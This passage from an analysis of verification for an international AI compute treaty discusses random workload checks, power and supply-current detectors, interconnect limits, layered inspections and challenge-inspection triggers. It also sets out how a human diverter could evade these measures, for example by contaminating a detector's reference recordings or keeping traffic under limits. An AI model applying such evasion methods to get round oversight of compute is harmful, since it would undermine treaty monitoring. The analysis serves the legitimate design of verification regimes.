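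Investigating each flag individually takes much less work. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the owner for an explanation, then sampling the suspicious area more heavily, and in extreme cases demanding that the owner switch off the chips during the investigation. If these investigations always reach the right conclusion, inspectors in this example need about 3,000 checks over the ten months, or ten a day, which seems manageable. They also have to look into about 30 false flags over that period.

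### Measuring power

A power meter outside the chips is attractive because the owner can't alter its readings through software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much hidden computation such a meter could rule out, and measured the energy that A100 chips used for different kinds of arithmetic. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and the numbers themselves (multiplying zeros, for instance, takes little energy). A cheat can therefore do the declared work with numbers that take less energy and use the energy saved for hidden computation.

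Suppose inspectors have the meter and can confirm that the declared work ran and which number format it used. In the worst case, they still can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do in the declared format at full speed. The figure exceeds one because hidden work can use a faster format. This is an upper limit that real schedules might never reach, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham ran a cheating schedule that hid 0.41 on the same scale.

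The upper limit falls to 0.059 if inspectors can also re-run the declared work on their own hardware, observe the chip's clock speed and make some favourable assumptions about the hidden job. That is still at least six times what a 1% diversion would use. Nobody can yet observe the clock speed reliably from outside. Watching for longer doesn't help much, because it averages out random noise in the meter but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about energy per operation.

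Fluctuations in the power supply reveal more than the total power drawn. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of a single H200 chip and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that alternated with declared inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It also flagged every recording in which training ran in the background, but the target share for that training was at least a quarter of the chip's time. Kimpson didn't test a background job with a 1% share, which is much harder to detect.

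The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need either a stricter rule or a way to combine evidence from many chips.

Kimpson also found that the owner could defeat the detector by running training while the inspectors made their reference recordings. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of background training, with no extra false alarms to warn the inspectors. A plutonium thief gains the same advantage by starting in the first week.

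A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper. Large training runs alternate between calculating and communicating about once a second. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues could detect this rhythm in at least 96% of five-minute recordings if the owner did not try to hide it. The best disguise they found hid it in 73% of recordings but nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model. After a day of monitoring, they caught 87% of the disguised runs. Longer monitoring would not have helped catch most of the rest, because the test flagged their recordings hardly more often than those of honest workloads.

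These results are for a training run that dominates the building. With or without that run, the simulated building contained several small training runs, each with a little over 1% of the AI load. The detector had to ignore them as background, and a 1% diversion would look much the same.

### Limiting the connections between servers

Inspectors could also try to prevent the hidden job by restricting how much data servers exchange. Servers that answer users' questions hardly need to communicate with one another, unlike copies of a model in training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two servers with two A100s each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB a second between the servers, compared with about 10 kB for answering text questions and about 700 kB for generating images.

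They propose a limit of 1 MB a second, with some exception for initially loading a model onto the servers. They also tried DiLoCo, a low-communication method, exchanging updates only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still caused an easily detected burst of 150 to 200 MB a second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider whether a cheat might train for longer under the limit. They don't regard this as a major concern because a reasonable limit would slow training by something like a factor of 100. That is a good argument if the cheat wants to use the servers full-time. But an owner who gives the hidden job only 1% of each server's time has already accepted a hundredfold slowdown per server and makes up for it by using many servers.

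By the proposal's own figures, sending 10 TB at 2 GB a second takes about 80 minutes, and sending 100 GB over the same period averages 20 MB a second. If the job gets 1% of the chip-time and spreads its transfers evenly, the average falls to 0.2 MB a second, or about 0.7 GB an hour. This is below both the proposed limit and the 2 GB an hour that triggers the alarm for total traffic.

The limit would still make the owner's training much less efficient. If each of the 12,500 servers trains its own copy of the model, Epoch AI's trend for split training implies that efficiency would fall by about a factor of six, so the ten-month run would take five years. The owner could instead use 125 servers full-time, which would reduce the loss to a factor of about 2.6 and the run to two years, but those servers would probably need strong compression to stay under the limit. These are long extrapolations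 from small experiments, but they suggest that a limit on connections would slow a patient diverter without stopping it.

The limit has other gaps. Reinforcement learning needs less communication than ordinary training. The prototype's monitor was also software running on the owner's machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe as trivial to fool. They report that a company called Amodo has built a version with separate network processors. Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean, have also built network taps, which record the content of what the chips send as well as the amount. All the prototypes described here are far from the scale of a 100,000-chip cluster.

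### What delay costs the diverter and what it gains

A slow run has to stay secret for longer. If there is a 1% chance each month that someone on the project talks, the chance of a leak is 10% over ten months and 32% over 3.2 years. Inspectors' methods may also improve in the meantime. Baker and colleagues point out that if programs are kept on file, inspectors can then examine them again, which might deter a violation that takes years.

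The hardware and the model also age, so Rahman put the longest worthwhile training run at about four and a half months today and about two years under a treaty that slows progress. Such a treaty would make slow diversion more attractive, because a model that took ten months to train would be less out of date when finished.

But delay also gives the diverter better algorithms. Assume again that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. An owner who diverts 0.25% of the cluster could start now and finish in 3.2 years, or wait 14 months, train for 11 months and finish in just over two years. (Waiting only pays if the run would otherwise take more than about 11 months, so the owner who diverts 1% should start immediately.)

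The later run needs only 28% as much chip-time, which also makes it harder to catch, because the chance that sampling detects the diversion depends on how many slots the owner takes, however slowly. With one check a day, that chance falls from 95% to about 56%. To keep it at 95%, inspectors would have to triple their rate of checking every year, from one slot a day to three and then nine.

### How often to close the accounts

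Taking 1% of the cluster for a month yields about 83 chip-years, or just over 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty's limit is 10^25 FLOP and inspectors restart their count each month, no month's loss at this rate will reach the limit. They therefore need to keep a running total for at least as long as a prohibited run could usefully last, which Rahman estimates would be about two years under a treaty. Checking the accounts every month is still worthwhile, because people can explain a discrepancy better while they remember what happened.

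Random checks don't have to wait for a closing date, since one confirmed bad slot is enough. The number of checks needed depends on how soon inspectors want to detect a diversion. One a day gives a 95% chance of catching the 1% diversion by the time the model is finished, when the owner may already have copied it. Shavit suggests that inspectors who want to intervene earlier should set their target at a fraction of the limit and sample continuously. For a 95% chance within the first month, they would need ten checks a day, which is still only ten server-hours out of 300,000.

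Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. To re-run inference, inspectors need the users' original questions. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing these questions would add only about 0.01% to the cost of answering them, but suggest deleting them after perhaps a few days because they can be sensitive. Daily checks could still work, but the questions would be gone by the time of an annual audit or a second look several years later.

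## Whether several layers of verification catch split and slow diversion

Satellites miss small sites, and the accounts of a declared cluster miss small thefts of chip-time. Delivery records or a technician may still expose the cheat, so most proposals combine several methods. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) review ten methods and give a way to evade each one. They hope for a "Swiss cheese" arrangement, in which one method covers the holes in another. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features inside chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, though they consider only thousands of chips running for months. Whether the layers would catch smaller or slower diversion depends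 largely on which ones the cheat has to get past.

### What each layer can detect

The IAEA glossary divides detection probability into two parts. Selection probability is the chance that inspectors check the right thing while the evidence still exists, which is lower when the diversion is short. Identification probability is the chance that they then recognise the evidence, which is lower when the diversion is small.

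Suppose inspectors visit a data centre once every 90 days, on a day the owner can't predict. A prohibited run on 10,000 H100s reaches 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so it has a 32% chance of overlapping with a visit. If a visit exposes half the runs it overlaps with, the chance of detection is 16%. A year-long run needs only 800 chips to reach the same total, and it overlaps with about four visits. If each visit has a 10% chance of exposing it, the chance of detection over the year is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%.

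Each layer of verification is nearly useless against diversions below a certain size or faster than a certain time. For satellites, the minimum size is around 10,000 H100s. A chip registry can detect a much smaller loss, but only at the next check. Whistleblowing depends on someone knowing enough to report and having time to decide to talk.

The next table compares five layers of verification for a diversion of 10^25 FLOP, ignoring the losses from splitting. Cells marked M are based on a measurement, those marked C are calculated from stated assumptions, those marked R follow from the rules of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and those marked J are judgements. Workload checks apply only if the single site is a declared cluster, and site detection applies only if it is hidden. The many small sites hold 16 H100s each, few enough that the treaty would leave them unmonitored.

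| Layer | One site, one month (10,000 H100s) | 625 sites, one month (10,000 H100s) | One site, one year (800 H100s) | 50 sites, one year (800 H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Good with monthly checks (C) | Weak if small owners are exempt (J) | Good with a large yearly sample (C) | Weak if small owners are exempt (J) |
| Workload checks | Good (C) | None (R) | Good, except for background jobs (C) | None (R) |
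| Site detection | Mostly good (M) | Almost none (J) | Poor (M) | Almost none (J) |
| Financial tracing | Fair: about $310 million of chips (J) | Fair, if someone links the buyers (J) | Poor: about $25 million of chips (J) | Poor (J) |
| Whistleblowers | Fair: many staff, little time (J) | Fair: more staff, little time (J) | Poor: few staff, more time (J) | Fair: more staff, more time (J) |

Only two of the twenty cells are based on a measurement, and both use the same small test of satellite images. The calculated cells assume that inspectors recognise a fake chip or a bad hour of computing when they check one. The other judgements could easily be wrong by a grade in either direction.

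The registry is weak against small sites if a treaty lets small owners keep 16 H100s, because all the chips in a hidden network may be at their registered locations. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to work in principle at any compute limit, but their scheme sends every new chip to a monitored facility.

Financial tracing has a good record in other fields. Wasil and colleagues cite a bank's report of suspicious transactions that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They also note that shell companies can defeat financial tracing, and chip smugglers have used such companies on a large scale.

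### Combining the layers

If the layers fail independently, a diversion escapes only when every one of them misses it. With detection probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one layer raises an alarm is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Two independent layers that each have a 50% chance of catching a diversion have a 75% chance together (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), and six have a 98% chance. But if the second layer misses everything the first one misses, the chance with two layers is still only 50%.

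Real layers usually fall somewhere in between, because some failures have a common cause. Let c be the chance that one event disables all the layers at once; for example, an official might warn the owner before every check. For a layer to detect 50% of diversions overall, it must detect a share q = 0.5 ÷ (1 − c) when that event has not happened. The combined chance for n such layers is then

P = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − q)^n].

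| Chance of a common failure | Two layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 98% |
| 20% | 69% | 80% |
| 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If there is a 20% chance that a common failure defeats every layer at once, no number of layers can raise the chance of detection above 80%. After the first two or three layers, inspectors would gain more by removing a common cause of failure than by adding another layer.

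Several layers of compute verification can fail from the same cause. The chip register supplies the starting figure for the accounts of chip-time, so an unregistered chip in a declared hall escapes both. In an example from Baker and colleagues, chips that refuse to run unapproved work are supposed to back up the search for hidden clusters, but someone first has to find the older chips that lack this feature, probably with satellites and informants. Human failures can overlap too. At THORP, the operator and Euratom both had process data but missed the leak for eight months.

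Layers can also reinforce one another. A cheat who builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, whose employees might talk. Someone who wants to plant a flaw in a chip design has to get the change past several layers of approval at the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues point out that in cases like these, evading one layer exposes the cheat to another, and two layers that each have a 50% chance of detection could together exceed the 75% expected if they were independent.

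Which effect is stronger probably depends on who is cheating. A company has to deal with outside suppliers, banks and a government that may want to catch it. A government can use its own engineers, and it controls the officials, the records and often the telephone lines, so the layers of verification are more likely to fail together.

### The diverter's best path

Multiplying all the layers together would overstate the result even if they were independent, because no single diversion has to pass all of them. Suppose the detection probabilities are 60% for workload checks, 40% for the registry, 20% for site detection, and 10% each for financial tracing and whistleblowers. The formula gives 84%. A diverter, however, can choose among three paths:

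| Path | Layers that apply | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden job in a declared cluster | Workload checks, whistleblowers | 64% |
| Missing chips at one hidden site | Registry, site detection, financial tracing, whistleblowers | 61% |
| Legal sets of 16 chips that secretly work together | Financial tracing, whistleblowers | 19% |

A diverter who knows these figures will take the third path, if it can supply the extra chips. The system then has a 19% chance of detecting the diversion. Baker and colleagues likewise say that the reliability of their own framework is determined by its least reliable check.

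Inspectors can respond by moving effort to the weak path. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty studied such decisions as inspection games, in which each side chooses its best strategy knowing that the other will do the same. In a very simple game, diversion can take one of two paths, through declared clusters or hidden sites. If inspectors spend a share x of their budget on declared clusters and the rest on hidden sites, they detect a diversion with probability 0.9x at declared clusters and 0.3(1 − x) at hidden sites.

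Spending half on each gives 45% and 15%, so the diverter uses a hidden site and faces a 15% risk. The inspectors do best when both paths are equally risky:

0.9x = 0.3(1 − x), so x = 0.25.

The chance of detection is then 22.5% on either path. Three quarters of the budget goes to the method that yields fewer detections per dollar, which would be hard to defend to anyone who judged inspectors by that measure.

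Now suppose that the diverter gains 1 from success, loses 3 if caught, and gets nothing by complying. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 25%, so this diverter cheats. If better workload checks raise the 0.9 to 1, the best detection probability rises only to 23.1%, and the diverter still cheats. If a better search for hidden sites raises the 0.3 to 0.4, the best detection probability rises to 27.7%, which deters the diverter. The payoffs are invented, and a government that expected a decisive advantage from the model would accept a much higher risk. But in general, improving a layer that the diverter can avoid achieves little.

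### Adding up across sites

The diverter can also take part of the total by each path. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their weakest-link rule doesn't account for this. A diverter who needs 800 chip-years could take 400 from declared clusters and 400 from hidden ones, and neither amount would reach a limit of 800. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

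The same problem arises across facilities, because the IAEA's traditional inspection goal covers one facility at a time. A state with ten plants could take 7 kg of plutonium from each. Each diversion would be below the 8 kg threshold, but the state would have 70 kg, or almost nine SQs.

Halving the limit would not solve this, because with ten sites the limit for each would have to be a tenth of the total. For ten clusters of 100,000 H100s and a total limit of 10^25 FLOP, that is 80 chip-years per cluster, or 0.08% of its annual capacity, which is far smaller than the error in any available accounting method. Adding up the results across sites is more promising.

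Suppose that each of these ten clusters loses 400 chip-years a year to a hidden job, and that the errors in their accounts are independent, each with a standard deviation of 400 chip-years. Together the clusters lose 4,000 chip-years a year, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors test each cluster separately and keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, they have a 45% chance of at least one alarm. The error in the total has a standard deviation of 400 × √10, or about 1,265 chip-years, so a single test of the total at the same false alarm rate has a 94% chance of detecting the loss.

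The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though. If inspectors assume the wrong chip utilisation at every site, the errors are all in the same direction and add up across sites, much as they do across weeks at a reprocessing plant. In the worst case, the error in the total is 4,000 chip-years and the chance of detection falls to 26%.

Inspectors should also test each site separately. If one cluster loses 1,200 chip-years and the others lose nothing, the separate tests have about a 67% chance of detecting the loss, while the test of the total has only a 24% chance, even with independent errors.

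The IAEA now evaluates each state as a whole, comparing the state's declarations and the inspection results with open sources and information from other governments. The agency can also design a safeguards approach for a "zone", which covers all material of one type in many accounting areas. An AI inspectorate would need the same authority to combine figures from competing companies that would prefer to report separately.

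Acquisition path analysis and its detection targets for particular steps help the agency decide where to look. For AI, analysts could list the ways a country might obtain a prohibited model: falsifying a job in a declared cluster, moving chips to a hidden hall, linking small, legal sets of chips, or stealing a strong model and training it further. They would then look for steps that several paths share. A hidden hall and a network of small sets both require chips, so factory and port records are relevant to both. Those records would not help detect a falsified job in a declared cluster, which would need its own detection target.

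The targets should differ between countries. A country with a few thousand chips and no leading AI company would need outside hardware for a large run, so inspectors could concentrate on imports. A country with a million declared chips could instead divert a tiny share of them, so workload checks would matter more.

State-wide checks also have to deal with borrowing, in which a plant that has lost material takes some from another plant during an inspection. The IAEA can inspect both plants at the same time so that nobody can present the same material twice. At fuel fabrication plants, it can instead inspect at random and at short notice. Operators send details of their activities to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, before they know when inspectors will come.

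A data centre could likewise borrow chips to fill its empty racks. To detect this, inspectors could choose chips from several centres and have them all sign random numbers within the same few minutes, with people on site to confirm where the chips are. Data centres can borrow computing jobs more easily than chips, because two of them can submit the same genuine training record to account for their computing time. Each would pass an inspection limited to its own records, so the inspectorate would have to compare records across the whole country to find the duplicate.

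### Whether more sites mean more witnesses

Splitting a run among more sites hides it better from satellites and power records. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programmes could still work, because a very decentralised network would probably involve many accomplices. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, small facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

Both can be right, since each site may have fewer workers while the whole network has more. If each person who knows about the violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report that year is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. Public lists of contributors to AI models suggest that a large project involves hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues count 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many workers, such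 as those who maintain the data centres.

But using more sites does not necessarily mean that more people know about the diversion. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and one technician could maintain many such sets without learning what they compute. A government could limit full knowledge of the diversion to a small group of vetted people and watch them closely. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, that group could shrink further.

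Baker and colleagues offer a partial answer: let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. A technician who has installed chips in a building could then notice that it is missing from the declaration, even if they know nothing of any prohibited training. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that the employer can't simply block calls between them. These measures work best against undeclared sites run by a declared organisation. They do less against a network of small, legal sets of chips, where there may be no omission to notice. Inspectors also can't arrange to meet the staff of a front company they have never heard of.

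Money might persuade more people to talk. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties their information brings in. In one case, three people shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million for misusing customers' funds. A treaty organisation may never collect a fine from a government that broke the treaty, so member states would have to fund the rewards in advance. They would also have to offer witnesses somewhere safe to live.

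Personnel layers probably become more effective as the number of sites grows, but by less than that number suggests. A network of 50 sites might add only a few informed people to a project that already had 20. Personnel layers should help more against the networks of thousands of sites needed for 10^26 FLOP, whose managers and buyers could see the pattern.

### Assurance and secrecy

Adding layers also gives inspectors more of the other side's secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares this to the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered three. Inspections would have provided assurance but also opportunities for spying. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests,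 which were the ones that would have needed inspectors.

To check a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could use the same data to learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. They might even infer the timing of a laboratory's experiments from a series of simple compliance reports. Better analysis makes both detection and spying more effective, and a government has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data it hands over now.

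Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. The argument applies to the problem of sums because the remedy, collecting data from every site in a country and analysing it together, would also create the most valuable collection a foreign intelligence service could obtain.

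One of several answers to this concern is Baker and colleagues' proposal for trusted clusters, computers on which inspectors can run tests on an owner's models, data and code. The inspectors would control the machines, while the owner would control the building and make sure that little more than a pass or fail result gets out. This could work well for checking a single job, but ten separate passes do not show whether ten small diversions add up to a violation. To detect that, the cluster would have to add up the sites' unexplained chip-time before releasing a result for the country, so competing companies would have to trust it with their data.

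The IAEA's additional protocol offers another model, called managed access. A state can ask for arrangements that protect sensitive information during a visit, but these must not stop the agency from doing what it needs to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. Inspectors of a data centre might be allowed to trace cables and count chips while screens stay covered. This would conceal a site's software better than its size, layout or purpose.

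Some information may also be less dangerous to share than governments fear. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though an enemy could have used the locations to choose targets.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing each check so that the inspected side can verify what information, beyond the answer about compliance, was collected, kept and disclosed. Independent teams would test how much information leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data. Daley concedes that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile state, and that it can't limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. Filterability would slow the loop but not stop it. The objection is therefore strongest against layers that collect detailed records in one place, and weaker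 against random checks that reveal little beyond the chip or job selected. Where the two offer similar assurance, negotiators have good reason to prefer random checks.

### When an anomaly should trigger a challenge inspection

All these layers will produce findings that nobody can immediately explain. The IAEA glossary defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency between records or between records and observations, and an anomaly as an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that stops the agency from reaching a conclusion. Refusing access or tampering with the agency's equipment can count as an anomaly, and so can the agency's failure, for any reason, to meet one of its objectives in a state. A state therefore doesn't benefit if it accidentally makes inspection impossible.

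A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit in response to a suspicion. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They warn that governments historically haven't requested formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They therefore propose that certain anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would be especially useful in an agreement dominated by the United States and China, since most other countries depend on one or the other.

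Automatic triggers for challenge inspections need a low false alarm rate. With 500 registered data centres and one test a month at each, a rate of 5% would cause 300 unnecessary inspections a year. A rate of 0.1% would cause six, but it would raise the alarm threshold from 1.645 to 3.09 standard deviations. A monthly loss of one standard deviation at a site would then have only about a 2% chance of triggering an alarm. Slow diversion would therefore rarely trigger an inspection if the rule applied to each month and site separately.

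Refused access, a broken seal, a chip the owner can't produce and a sampled job the owner can't reproduce should each trigger an inspection after the owner has had a short time to explain, because honest owners should rarely have such problems. Small gaps in the accounts should be added to running totals for each site and for the country. If the accounts are accurate enough to avoid constant false alarms, half the treaty's limit would be a reasonable trigger for the national total. An anonymous tip should count only if another layer gives it some support, since a rival could have invented it.

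The running total should include even tiny gaps. When the IAEA sends states its lists of nuclear transfers that it could not match, it leaves out amounts below about 0.002 SQ, or 16 grams of plutonium. The equivalent for a limit of 10^25 FLOP is 1.6 chip-years. It is sensible to ignore one gap of that size, but 500 of them add up to the limit.

Baker and colleagues propose escalating gradually after a trigger and switching off the chips only as a last resort. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a cheat can't build a large violation out of many small, unproven ones.

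For a large cluster, this sequence may be too slow. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of an inspection under the additional protocol, though it can give two hours or less for some visits to a site where its inspectors are already working. In 24 hours, 100,000 H100s could pass the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues more than three times over. At that scale, a serious anomaly would have to trigger a pause in the suspicious job before inspectors arrive. An honest owner would lose up to 274 chip-years for each day of a false alarm, so the treaty should also specify who pays for the lost time.
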